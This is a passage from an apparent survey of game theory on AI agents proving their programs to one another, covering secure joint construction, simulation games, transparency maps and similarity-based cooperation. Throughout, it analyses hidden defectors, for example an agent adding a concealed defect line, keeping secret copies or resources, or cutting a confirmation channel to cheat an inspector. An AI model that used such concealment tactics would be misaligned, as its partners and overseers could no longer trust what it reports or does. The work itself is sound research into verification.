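A procedure then contains only finitely many calculations. For example, a procedure with at most ten steps and two possible results per calculation contains at most 1,023. Some level is therefore the highest that any calculation covers, and the procedure itself appears one level above it.

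Without these limits, Lipman extends the numbering past the finite levels using ordinals. A new level combines all the finite ones, another comes after it, and so on. He proves that the hierarchy closes at some stage, provided there is a cap, possibly infinite, on how many levels one calculation can draw on. That stage must be so far along that no single procedure has enough branches to use levels all the way up to it. The levels a procedure uses then have an upper bound below that stage, so the procedure was already available earlier.

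The cap rules out a diagonal argument. If a calculation could respond to the possible states in any way, there would be at least as many calculations as sets of states. Georg Cantor proved that any collection has more subsets than members, so the agent would have more options than states, and the states couldn't represent all its uncertainty about those options.

Lipman concludes that economists can assume, without contradiction, that an agent with limited powers picks the option that seems best to it. Only the economist who builds the model works through the levels, so the agent doesn't have to.

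The proof is little help to an outside inspector. It shows that a closed model exists but not how to construct it, and it takes as given the agent's view of its own options, which is what the inspector wants to find out. The inspector also can't use closure to tell an honest imitator from a cheat, because both can have closed hierarchies.

The finite version doesn't help much either. The inspector already knew that a finite machine's series of overrides ends somewhere, but still can't tell which one is last.

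Lipman also remarks that, in his model, no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. If real agents are like this, even an honest agent might be unable to tell the inspector exactly when it will end its cooperation routine.

### Watching a new agent from the start

The inspector could watch a new agent being built instead of examining the old one. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) compares cooperation between two AIs with cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs but take on more "agency costs", the costs of getting managers and staff to serve the owners.

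Two AIs could merge by building a third that would pursue a weighted average of their aims. They would give it all their information and physical assets. Dai argues that this would involve no lasting agency costs, because the two AIs would only have to check the new one while they built it. He writes that this check seems much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

In 2009 Wei Dai named the technique "secure joint construction" and credited the underlying method to Tim Freeman. In Freeman's version, an agent that wants to prove what program it runs has a new machine built from scratch to run that program, while the other agent watches. It then gives the new machine its resources and shuts down. Dai's version requires one change, which is that the other agent also hands over its resources and shuts down. (The 2008 message already has both AIs checking the new one during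 construction, and it doesn't mention Freeman, so it is hard to say how much of the idea came from each of them.)

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. The agents bargain until they agree on a program.
2. They build a machine to run it, in a place that both can watch.
3. They transfer their resources to the machine.
4. They shut down.

After the transfer, the new machine makes the move. The hidden line that the old agent added to FairBot can still set that agent's variable to "defect", but nothing acts on the variable any more. A hidden exit rule, whatever governs that rule, and any sub-agents likewise have no effect on the move.

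The inspector therefore only has to show that whatever the old agent hides has no resources left to act with, rather than that it hides nothing. Since the inspector doesn't need to read the old agent, agents that can't produce a readable version of themselves can also use the method. An agent can also keep its secrets, since it discloses only its half of the bargaining.

### The construction service

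Dai also described a version simple enough to analyse as a game. A trusted construction service receives a text from each player and builds one machine for each distinct text, using that text as the machine's program. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to the machine built from its text. If it does, the machine makes that player's move. The machines and any players who kept their resources then play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

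Let both players submit this program:

```
if both players have transferred their resources: cooperate for both
else: defect
```

The service builds one machine, because the texts are the same. A player now faces these payoffs:

| | The other transfers | The other keeps its resources and defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player transfers** | 3 | 1 |
| **Player keeps its resources and defects** | 1 | 1 |

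The machine defects when it has only one player's resources. So if the other player transfers, transferring yields 3 and keeping yields at most 1. If the other player keeps its resources, the machine defects for the player who transferred, as that player would have done anyway. Transferring is therefore never worse than keeping, and is sometimes better.

A player could also submit a different text. The service would then build two machines, and neither would receive both players' resources. The machine with the agreed program would defect, and the player who deviated would get at most 1. So it is an equilibrium for both players to submit the agreed program and transfer, and each gets 3. (It is also an equilibrium for both to submit "always defect" and get 1. The service makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to agree on a program.)

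The agreed text plays the same role as the copy-matching program, and the service plays the same role as Tennenholtz's shared computer. Dai conjectured that joint construction and reading each other's code make the same agreements possible. The conjecture holds up well in a simplified game where each player submits a joint plan and a fallback. If the plans match, the service carries out the plan. Otherwise, each player's fallback decides its move. Any plan that gives each player at least its floor is an equilibrium, because if one player deviates, the other's fallback can hold it to its floor. This is nearly the same range of outcomes as in Tennenholtz's theorem, but the joint machine can also use one coin toss for both players' moves, whereas the players in that theorem randomised independently.

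Two agents that build a successor jointly may need a shared coin flip. Suppose each cares only about how much of a dollar it gets, and they build the successor to maximise a weighted average of the two amounts. If the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, the successor gives the whole dollar to the agent with the larger weight. With equal weights, it has no reason to prefer any split. The agents can instead draw the weights at random before building it. To make the draw fair, each agent can choose 0 or 1 at random, and the first agent gets the larger weight if the sum is odd. Neither can bias the result if both must choose before seeing the other's number.

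### Resources and copies held back

Even an inspector that can do without a complete account of the agent's program needs one of its resources. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only resource is control over one move, and the service can see who has it. Outside a game, an agent may have a second factory, money held under another name, or a copy of itself on a distant machine. One critic of joint construction asked what would stop an agent from secretly building another successor. The agent might even attack while its partner was transferring everything.

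A defender of the idea replied that the new agent would outcompete whatever remained of the old ones. If two agents each have 100 units of resources and one secretly keeps 10, the new agent has 190 units against 10. That is reassuring if the outcome depends on who has more, but much less so if 10 units can destroy most of the other 190, or if the attack comes before the new agent is ready to defend itself.

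Large resources are easier to find than lines of code. A factory needs land, electricity and deliveries, which an inspector can look for without the agent's help, as nuclear inspectors do when searching for undeclared sites. Undeclared computing power is harder to detect, but a limit on computing power can still help.

Information may be the hardest thing to hand over, because the old agent still has it afterwards. The new agent can change its passwords, but it can't make a hidden copy of the old agent forget where the new one is vulnerable. A proof of secure erasure would cover only the machines the inspector knows about. A copy with no resources of its own could persuade somebody else to supply some. Some assets, such as a licence or a privilege that a third party granted, may not be transferable.

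Defenders have suggested the United Nations as a precedent, since states founded it together, fund it and monitor it. A critic answered that it can't enforce its members' agreements. The comparison illustrates the objection well, because the members kept their armies. A company merger is a closer match, but companies can rely on courts to enforce the transfer of assets.

### Who hands over first

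Even two honest agents might each wait for the other to transfer. In the construction game this isn't a problem, because a player loses nothing by going first. Dai's general solution is to design the new machine so that if only one agent transfers, the machine does exactly what that agent would have done. It carries out the joint plan only if both transfer.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "what the first agent would have done" is simply *defect*. For a larger agent, the new machine might have to contain the first agent's whole decision procedure as a fallback, which the second agent may not be able to read. It matters more that the second agent can verify the few lines that decide whether to start the fallback, because a fallback that never runs can't do anything. The second agent would also want its resources returned before the fallback starts. Otherwise, a dispute about whether the second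 agent's transfer was complete could leave the first agent in control of both agents' resources.

The agents can also transfer a little at a time. If each has 100 units and they take turns handing over one unit, neither is ever more than one unit ahead. Another critic pointed out that an agent could still lose one unit if its partner stopped after receiving it.

### Whether the new agent has to earn the same trust

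Some critics think joint construction leaves the original problem unsolved, because each agent now has to trust the successor instead of the other agent. They are partly right, since the inspector still has to work out what the agreed program will do and still depends on the tools that build the machine. An agent that understands the design better than its partner could also propose a program with a flaw that only it knows how to exploit.

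The agents can reduce these risks by choosing a simple program, which is easy if the new agent only has to make one move. But a program that must manage all the affairs of both its builders and pursue a weighted average of their aims won't be simple, and its behaviour may be nearly as hard to predict as that of the agents it replaces.

One clear advantage of the new agent is that it has no past. An existing agent controls the premises that an inspector visits and has had time to prepare them. An inspector that looks everywhere may also learn secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. If the new agent is built on neutral ground, neither side controls the surroundings. The machine starts empty and both sides can examine each part before they install it, so neither has a better opportunity than the other to hide something. The old agents can also keep their own workings private.

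Neutral ground may be hard to find. Dai raises a related difficulty about minds that can't merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could all adopt one combined aim, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify that each has done so. Such groups might keep combining until only two were left, and Dai asks who could then act as the third party. Two agents with no third party would have to guard the building site against each other. If they are very far apart, they may be unable to watch the same site.

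### The first agent to prove an unfair commitment

A reliable way of proving what program one runs also creates a new danger, as Dai pointed out. Suppose agent A can prove its program to agent B whether or not B wants the proof. Before B can prove anything, A adopts this program and proves that it has done so:

```
if the other program always cooperates: cooperate with probability 0.4
else: defect
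```

B gets 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 on average if it submits a program that always cooperates, and at most 1 if it submits anything else. So B submits the cooperating program, and A averages 4.2. A can demand even more. If its program cooperates with probability q, B averages 3q, which is more than 1 as long as q is above 1/3. With q just above 1/3, A gets about 4.33 and B gets barely more than it would from mutual defection. If both agents rush to adopt such a program, neither meets an unconditional cooperator, so both defect and each gets 1.

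B could protect itself with a policy of refusing unfair terms, even when accepting them would leave it better off. A would then get 1 by making its demand and 3 by offering equal terms. But this works only if A knows that B will refuse. If B has to prove that it will, the outcome again depends on which agent proves its program first.

Dai proposes changing how the proof works. In the dangerous version, a trusted device receives A's text and reports to B whether A is running it. In the safer version, A and B each submit a text. The device reports a match to both if the two texts are identical and A is running that program. B submits only the text of a program that shares the gains equally. If A has adopted the greedy program, the device reports no match, B defects, and A gets no benefit from its commitment.

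This protection is incomplete, because A can describe its greedy program in an ordinary message. B would then be tempted to submit that text to find out whether the threat is real, since B gets 1.2 instead of 1 by giving in to a real threat. A's threat fails only if B will not submit the text and A expects B not to.

A proof that relies on messages has another weakness. An agent can block the final confirmation from reaching its own program, which then defects, while the other agent's program receives the confirmation and cooperates. Dai suggested that the two programs exchange a long series of random ones and zeros over a channel that the agents can cut but can't read. Each program cooperates only after it has received a certain number of ones. To cheat, an agent would have to guess when to cut the channel, after the other program had reached that number but before its own had. A larger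 number makes a correct guess less likely. A jointly built machine avoids the problem because it makes both moves itself, so there is no confirmation to block.

Joint construction also seems to prevent unfair commitments, since the service builds a shared machine only if both players submit the same text. But Freeman's original procedure could help a greedy agent make such a commitment. While B watches, A could have a machine built to run the greedy program, give it everything A has, and shut down. B would then have proof of what the machine runs, but no one to bargain with. B therefore has a reason to insist that they agree on the design before it watches any construction.

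## A Prisoner's Dilemma against a program seen only in part

An inspector that can't arrange a joint construction has to act on incomplete evidence. How much evidence it needs depends on what it could gain and lose.

Suppose the opponent is either the conditional cooperator it disclosed or a hidden defector, which is the same program with an extra line that changes "cooperate" to "defect". Let p be the probability the inspector assigns to the disclosure being honest. Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation (3 in the standard table), P for mutual defection (1), and S for cooperating with a defector (0).

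If the inspector defects, it gets P from either program, because a conditional cooperator doesn't cooperate with a defector. If it cooperates, it gets R with probability p and S otherwise. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ P, which means p ≥ (P − S)/(R − S)

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 1/3. The inspector should cooperate even if it thinks the opponent is almost twice as likely to be a cheat as to be honest. The temptation payoff of 5 plays no part, because neither program ever cooperates while the inspector defects. (The greedy agent in the previous section faced the same limit.)

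The threshold is much higher if exploitation does real damage. If S is −20, it is 21/23, or about 0.91.

### What a test adds

Suppose the inspector starts with an even prior, p = 1/2, and runs a test that honest agents always pass. The test misses 37% of concealments, the same rate as the audit that read 10,000 of a million addresses when a cheat had altered 100. Out of 200 opponents, all 100 honest ones pass, and so do 37 of the 100 cheats. An opponent that passes is therefore honest with probability 100/137, or about 0.73.

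That is well above 1/3 but below 0.91, so an inspector that could lose 20 should defect whether its opponent passed or failed the test. Such an inspector therefore gains nothing by running the test.

With the standard payoffs, an inspector with an even prior would cooperate even without the test. The test still helps because it exposes 63 of the 100 cheats, and the inspector gets 1 instead of 0 against each one it exposes. The test is more useful to a more suspicious inspector, who defects without it but cooperates after a pass if the prior is between about 0.16 and 1/3.

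The inspector with more at stake needs a better test. Two independent audits would raise the probability to 0.88, which still isn't enough, but three would raise it to 0.95. The inspector could also run one larger audit of about 23,300 addresses, which would miss 100 alterations less than 9.5% of the time.

### If the possible loss has no limit

Some people object that no test could be good enough. An agent that trusts a powerful opponent by mistake might be destroyed, and the possible loss then seems unbounded. The thresholds do rise towards 1 as the loss grows:

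| Payoff if exploited (S) | Cooperate if p is at least | Highest miss rate that is good enough, from an even prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | any |
| −20 | 0.91 | 9.5% |
| −200 | 0.990 | 1.0% |
| −2,000 | 0.9990 | 0.1% |

The threshold stays below 1 for any finite loss, and some tests are extremely accurate. A device that keeps a 1,000-byte program passes the erasure test only about once in 10²⁴⁰⁸ attempts. The inspector's main doubt is then whether the test's assumptions hold. If one cheat in a thousand has memory that the inspector doesn't know about, at least that fraction of cheats will pass, however often the inspector repeats the test. An inspector who starts with even odds that the other agent is cheating then can't justify cooperating if S is below about −2,000.

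If the loss is infinite, the inspector would have to be certain before cooperating, and no test can make it certain. But an infinite loss is also a reason to avoid any other action that might lead to it, including defection. Suppose mutual defection means a conflict in which the inspector has a 5% chance of being destroyed. If avoiding destruction outweighs everything else, the inspector should take whichever action makes destruction less likely, so it should cooperate if p is above 0.95. The objection is therefore much weaker when defecting is also dangerous.

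The inspector can also look for a deal that puts less at risk. The threshold falls if the deal cuts the possible loss by a larger proportion than the gain. For example, if the inspector accepts 2 from cooperation instead of 3, and the worst payoff rises from −20 to −1, the threshold drops from 0.91 to 0.67, and passing the single test would be enough. Dividing every payoff by ten doesn't change the threshold, because the formula depends only on ratios.

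### Paying to simulate the other player

The even prior was an assumption, and it can be wrong because disclosing agents choose whether to conceal anything. Airport searchers don't have to outwit every smuggler if they can make smuggling not worth the risk. Airport security works partly because most people who might smuggle something expect a search and leave it at home.

Suppose agents expect the inspector to run the 37% test and cooperate with those that pass. As with the storage audit, agents would gain from cheating only if the test missed more than half of concealments. Agents that care only about these payoffs will therefore be honest, and the inspector's prior that an agent is honest should be close to 1. This holds even if the inspector's S is −20, because that doesn't change the agents' payoffs. But if agents expect the inspector to defect whatever the test shows, they gain nothing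 from honesty, so the inspector has no reason to assume they are honest, and either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

Tests also cost money, which gives the inspector a reason to skip them. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analyze this situation in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. In their example, Alice is thinking of letting a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the assistant and learn what it will do.

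She can't simulate every time in equilibrium. If she did, the company would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly. If she always trusted it blindly, it would defect. The equilibrium makes each side indifferent:

- A simulation saves Alice $100,000 whenever the company would have defected, so it is worth exactly its price if the company defects 7% of the time.
- The company gets $25,000 by cooperating, or $150,000 by defecting if Alice trusts it blindly. These are equally good if she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five.

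On average, Alice then gains $16,250 and the company $25,000. But there is also an equilibrium in which the company usually defects and Alice, expecting this, walks away without simulating.

The 93% prior on honesty in the cooperative equilibrium comes from the price of the check. If the price falls to $1,000, the company defects only 1% of the time. Alice still simulates five times in six, because that rate depends only on the company's payoffs.

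The same calculation applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a perfect check lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.1, then with the standard payoffs, 10% of opponents are hidden defectors and the inspector checks half of all opponents. If S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, is −20, the inspector still checks half, but only about 0.5% of opponents are hidden defectors. Checking is worthwhile at this lower rate because each defector caught prevents a larger loss.

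In this model, Alice sees only the parts of the program she pays to see, but she sees them accurately. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulated program is the one that will act, and that it either can't tell a simulation from the real game or can't respond to the difference. They also find games in which the option to simulate leaves both players worse off, for instance when a player will cooperate only if it can keep something private.

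### When the simulation reveals only a probability

The simulated agent might have a random number generator that Alice can't predict. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) suppose that Alice learns from the simulation only how likely the agent is to cooperate. In this version, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot acts for him. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000, but if it defects, Bob keeps the whole loan. A simulation costs $2,000.

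Bob would do better submitting a robot that cooperates 99% of the time than one that always cooperates, since Alice would hardly refuse to lend over a 1% risk once she had paid for the simulation. By the same reasoning, he can lower the rate to about 83% (100/120), where she just breaks even by lending. She then can't earn back the $2,000 the simulation costs, so she doesn't run it, and in the only equilibrium she refuses to lend.

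This changes if Alice can also choose a safer but less profitable arrangement, in which each of them gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates and she loses only $25,000 if it defects. The robot can't tell which arrangement she chose. If Bob's robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time (75/85), Alice prefers the safer arrangement, and Bob's average gain falls from about $29,000 to $12,000. So he has the robot cooperate about 88% of the time, which gives Alice an average gain of nearly $6,000, enough to cover the cost of the simulation. He still occasionally submits a robot that always defects, but he does so rarely if simulation is cheap.

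The safer arrangement limits Alice's loss and gives Bob a reason to behave better. But she still needs to know the robot's true probability of cooperating, and a hidden line that she doesn't simulate would make her figure wrong.

### A belief in place of the opponent's code

A player may have only a rough idea of which program it faces. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about which program it faces, rather than its opponent's code. Both players choose from a list of programs known to both, and the belief assigns a probability to each program on the list. A rule called a transparency map determines what belief the opponent receives about each program.

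At one extreme, the map produces the same belief whatever program the opponent submits. A program's move then can't depend on the opponent's program, so choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and both players defect. At the other extreme, the map always puts probability 1 on the opponent's actual program. Each program's move can then depend on exactly which program it faces, and mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, as in an ordinary program game.

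Between these extremes, a program needs a rule for acting on its belief. Duclaux and colleagues adapt ordinary programs as follows:

```
for each program on the list:
    work out whether to cooperate with it
add up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with
if the total is at least α: cooperate
else: defect
```

A higher α makes the program more cautious. For example, a version of FairBot might assign a 60% probability to facing another FairBot, 30% to an unconditional cooperator and 10% to an unconditional defector. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities total 0.9, so it cooperates if α is 0.8 and defects if α is 1.

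The threshold derived above is one way to choose α from the payoffs. The paper's payoffs are 3 for temptation, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited, which again give a threshold of 1/3. The researchers, however, vary α independently of the payoffs.

Unlike FairBot, the adapted program can be exploited, since its belief may favour cooperators when the opponent is a defector. The paper also identifies a condition under which beliefs do not help. Whatever program a player submits, and whatever belief that program receives, the player could replace it with one that makes whichever move the player chooses and gives the opponent the same belief. If this holds for both players, the equilibria in which neither player randomises have exactly the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

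A player can reward or punish only what it can detect, and here nothing it detects depends on the opponent's move. For example, learning an agent's programming language, its maker and the names of its variables would not help an inspector cooperate.

### How cooperation varies with transparency

Duclaux and colleagues tested the model with eight programs. Four were an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, FairBot with a limit on proof length, and the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The other four decided by simulating their opponents against fixed programs. One of these copied whatever its opponent would do against an unconditional cooperator.

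Each belief gave the most weight to the programs most similar to the actual opponent. The researchers measured similarity in two ways. The behavioural measure is the number of the eight opponents that two programs treat differently. The syntactic measure is the number of edits needed to turn one program's source code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

They then varied how precisely the beliefs identified the actual program. Their transparency level t is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so a level of 0.5 corresponds to 1.5 bits. They computed the equilibria for every combination of 101 levels from 0 to 1 and nine values of α. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common.

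For each value of α in the table, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at a particular level of transparency and remained one at every higher level:

| Caution (α) | Transparency needed, behavioural measure | Transparency needed, syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With α at 0.8 and the behavioural measure, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges they cycled instead, with both sides cooperating about a fifth of the time.

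A program with α = 1 needs full transparency because any lower level leaves some probability that its opponent is the unconditional defector. This is another form of the objection about unbounded losses, since a program that requires certainty will not cooperate with any opponent it doesn't know completely.

The exact thresholds probably don't apply in other settings. The list has only eight programs, and two of the match-ups depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. The table assumes one answer to that problem. Under the other answer, populations still reached full cooperation at high transparency, but each level of caution no longer had a single threshold.

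The programs also act on their beliefs as given. No two of the eight behave identically, so at any level above zero the behavioural map gives the actual opponent the highest probability. A program that assumed it faced the likeliest opponent would always have been right. The experiment therefore shows how cautious programs respond to vague beliefs, not how much a cleverer program could infer from the same signals.

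Each player also knows for certain what every listed program does, that the opponent's program is on the list, and that the belief comes from the program that runs. A cheat can't submit an unlisted program, and can produce FairBot's signal while running another program only if the map allows it.

### A single number that measures similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each program gets even less information, only one number that indicates how different the two programs are.

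In their simplest example, each player picks a threshold θ, and its program cooperates if the number it receives is at most θ. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both choose θ = 1, the gap is zero and both always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 1 − x, with x no more than 1/2. The gap is now x, so the other program defects with probability x. The player's own program defects with probability 2x, because the gap adds x to its number and its threshold is also x lower.

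The example uses a temptation payoff of 4 and the standard values for the other three payoffs. A player who lowers its threshold averages 3 − x, so it gains nothing by doing so. But with a temptation payoff of 5, the average is 3 + x − 2x², which reaches 3.125 at x = 1/4, so full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium with this amount of noise. The highest threshold the players can share in equilibrium is 2/3, where each cooperates two-thirds of the time and gets about 2.56.

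With a suitable measure of difference, a single number can support as many equilibrium outcomes as full access to the code. The paper proves that any outcome in which each player gets more than its floor is an equilibrium for some measure. The measure in the proof indicates only whether both players submitted the agreed programs, much as the copy-matching program does. More natural measures narrow the range of outcomes. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and under some conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, which rules out the unequal outcomes that full access to the code allows.

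The researchers also trained neural networks on a harder version of the game, in which cooperating is itself a complicated task. The payoff was −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. When two networks learned only to respond to each other, they ended up close to mutual defection in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. The networks then settled on partial cooperation in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

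The players know almost nothing about each other's code here, but they have to trust the similarity score. The score must also measure how similarly the two programs make this particular decision, because FairBot and FairBot with one hidden line have nearly identical code but make opposite moves. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine that a mediator might supply the score, or that agents might see that both programs came from the same code base. A shared code base is weak evidence if either side could have added a line afterwards.

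In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a player that considers changing its move treats this as evidence that a similar opponent would change too. The paper measures similarity by a number b, where 0 gives ordinary equilibrium and 1 describes exact copies, which must choose whatever is best for them when they all act alike. On a simple reading, b is the chance that the opponent makes the same switch. A player that abandons mutual cooperation then expects 1 with probability b and 5 otherwise, instead of a certain 3, so cooperating is better if b is above 1/2. The player still has to know b, and a hidden defector would want to appear as similar as possible.

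### Disclosure that depends on the other's disclosure

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies players that, unlike the disclosing agents discussed so far, have an honest reason to hide something. In its example, one country proposes a division of disputed territory to another, and if the second refuses, they fight. The first doesn't know how strong the second's army is. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it offers less than a strong opponent would accept. The second country could prevent a war by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country would attack if it knew the weak point, but not on an even guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one.

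A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and end up in a war that both sides would rather avoid. Its refusal does not prove that it is weak. An inspector that treats every refusal as concealment will misjudge honest agents that have something to protect.

In the proposed solution, each player submits a commitment device that reveals the player's private information only if the other player's device is committed to revealing that player's information and carrying out the agreed plan. The first country would have to commit, before it learned anything, not to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least its floor, which accounts for what the players don't know about each other.

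The paper also shows how programs could do this without matching each other's text. Its program extends the grounded program by simulating both what the other program would reveal and how it would act. Like the grounded program, it relies on a small probability ε of cooperating without a full check, so a cheat can gain a little. If the highest payoff in the game is 5, the paper limits that gain to about 0.54 for ε = 0.05 and 0.10 for ε = 0.01.

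Players in this model may withhold information about their strength or weak point, but anything they reveal is true by assumption. Each device can also condition on what the other device really is. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent would still have to show that the code it shared actually governs its behaviour.

Sharing the code may also expose the private information in it. One suggestion is for each agent to place a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what they decide to do and to reveal. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. The agents would have to verify that the box works as described and that each copy matches its original.
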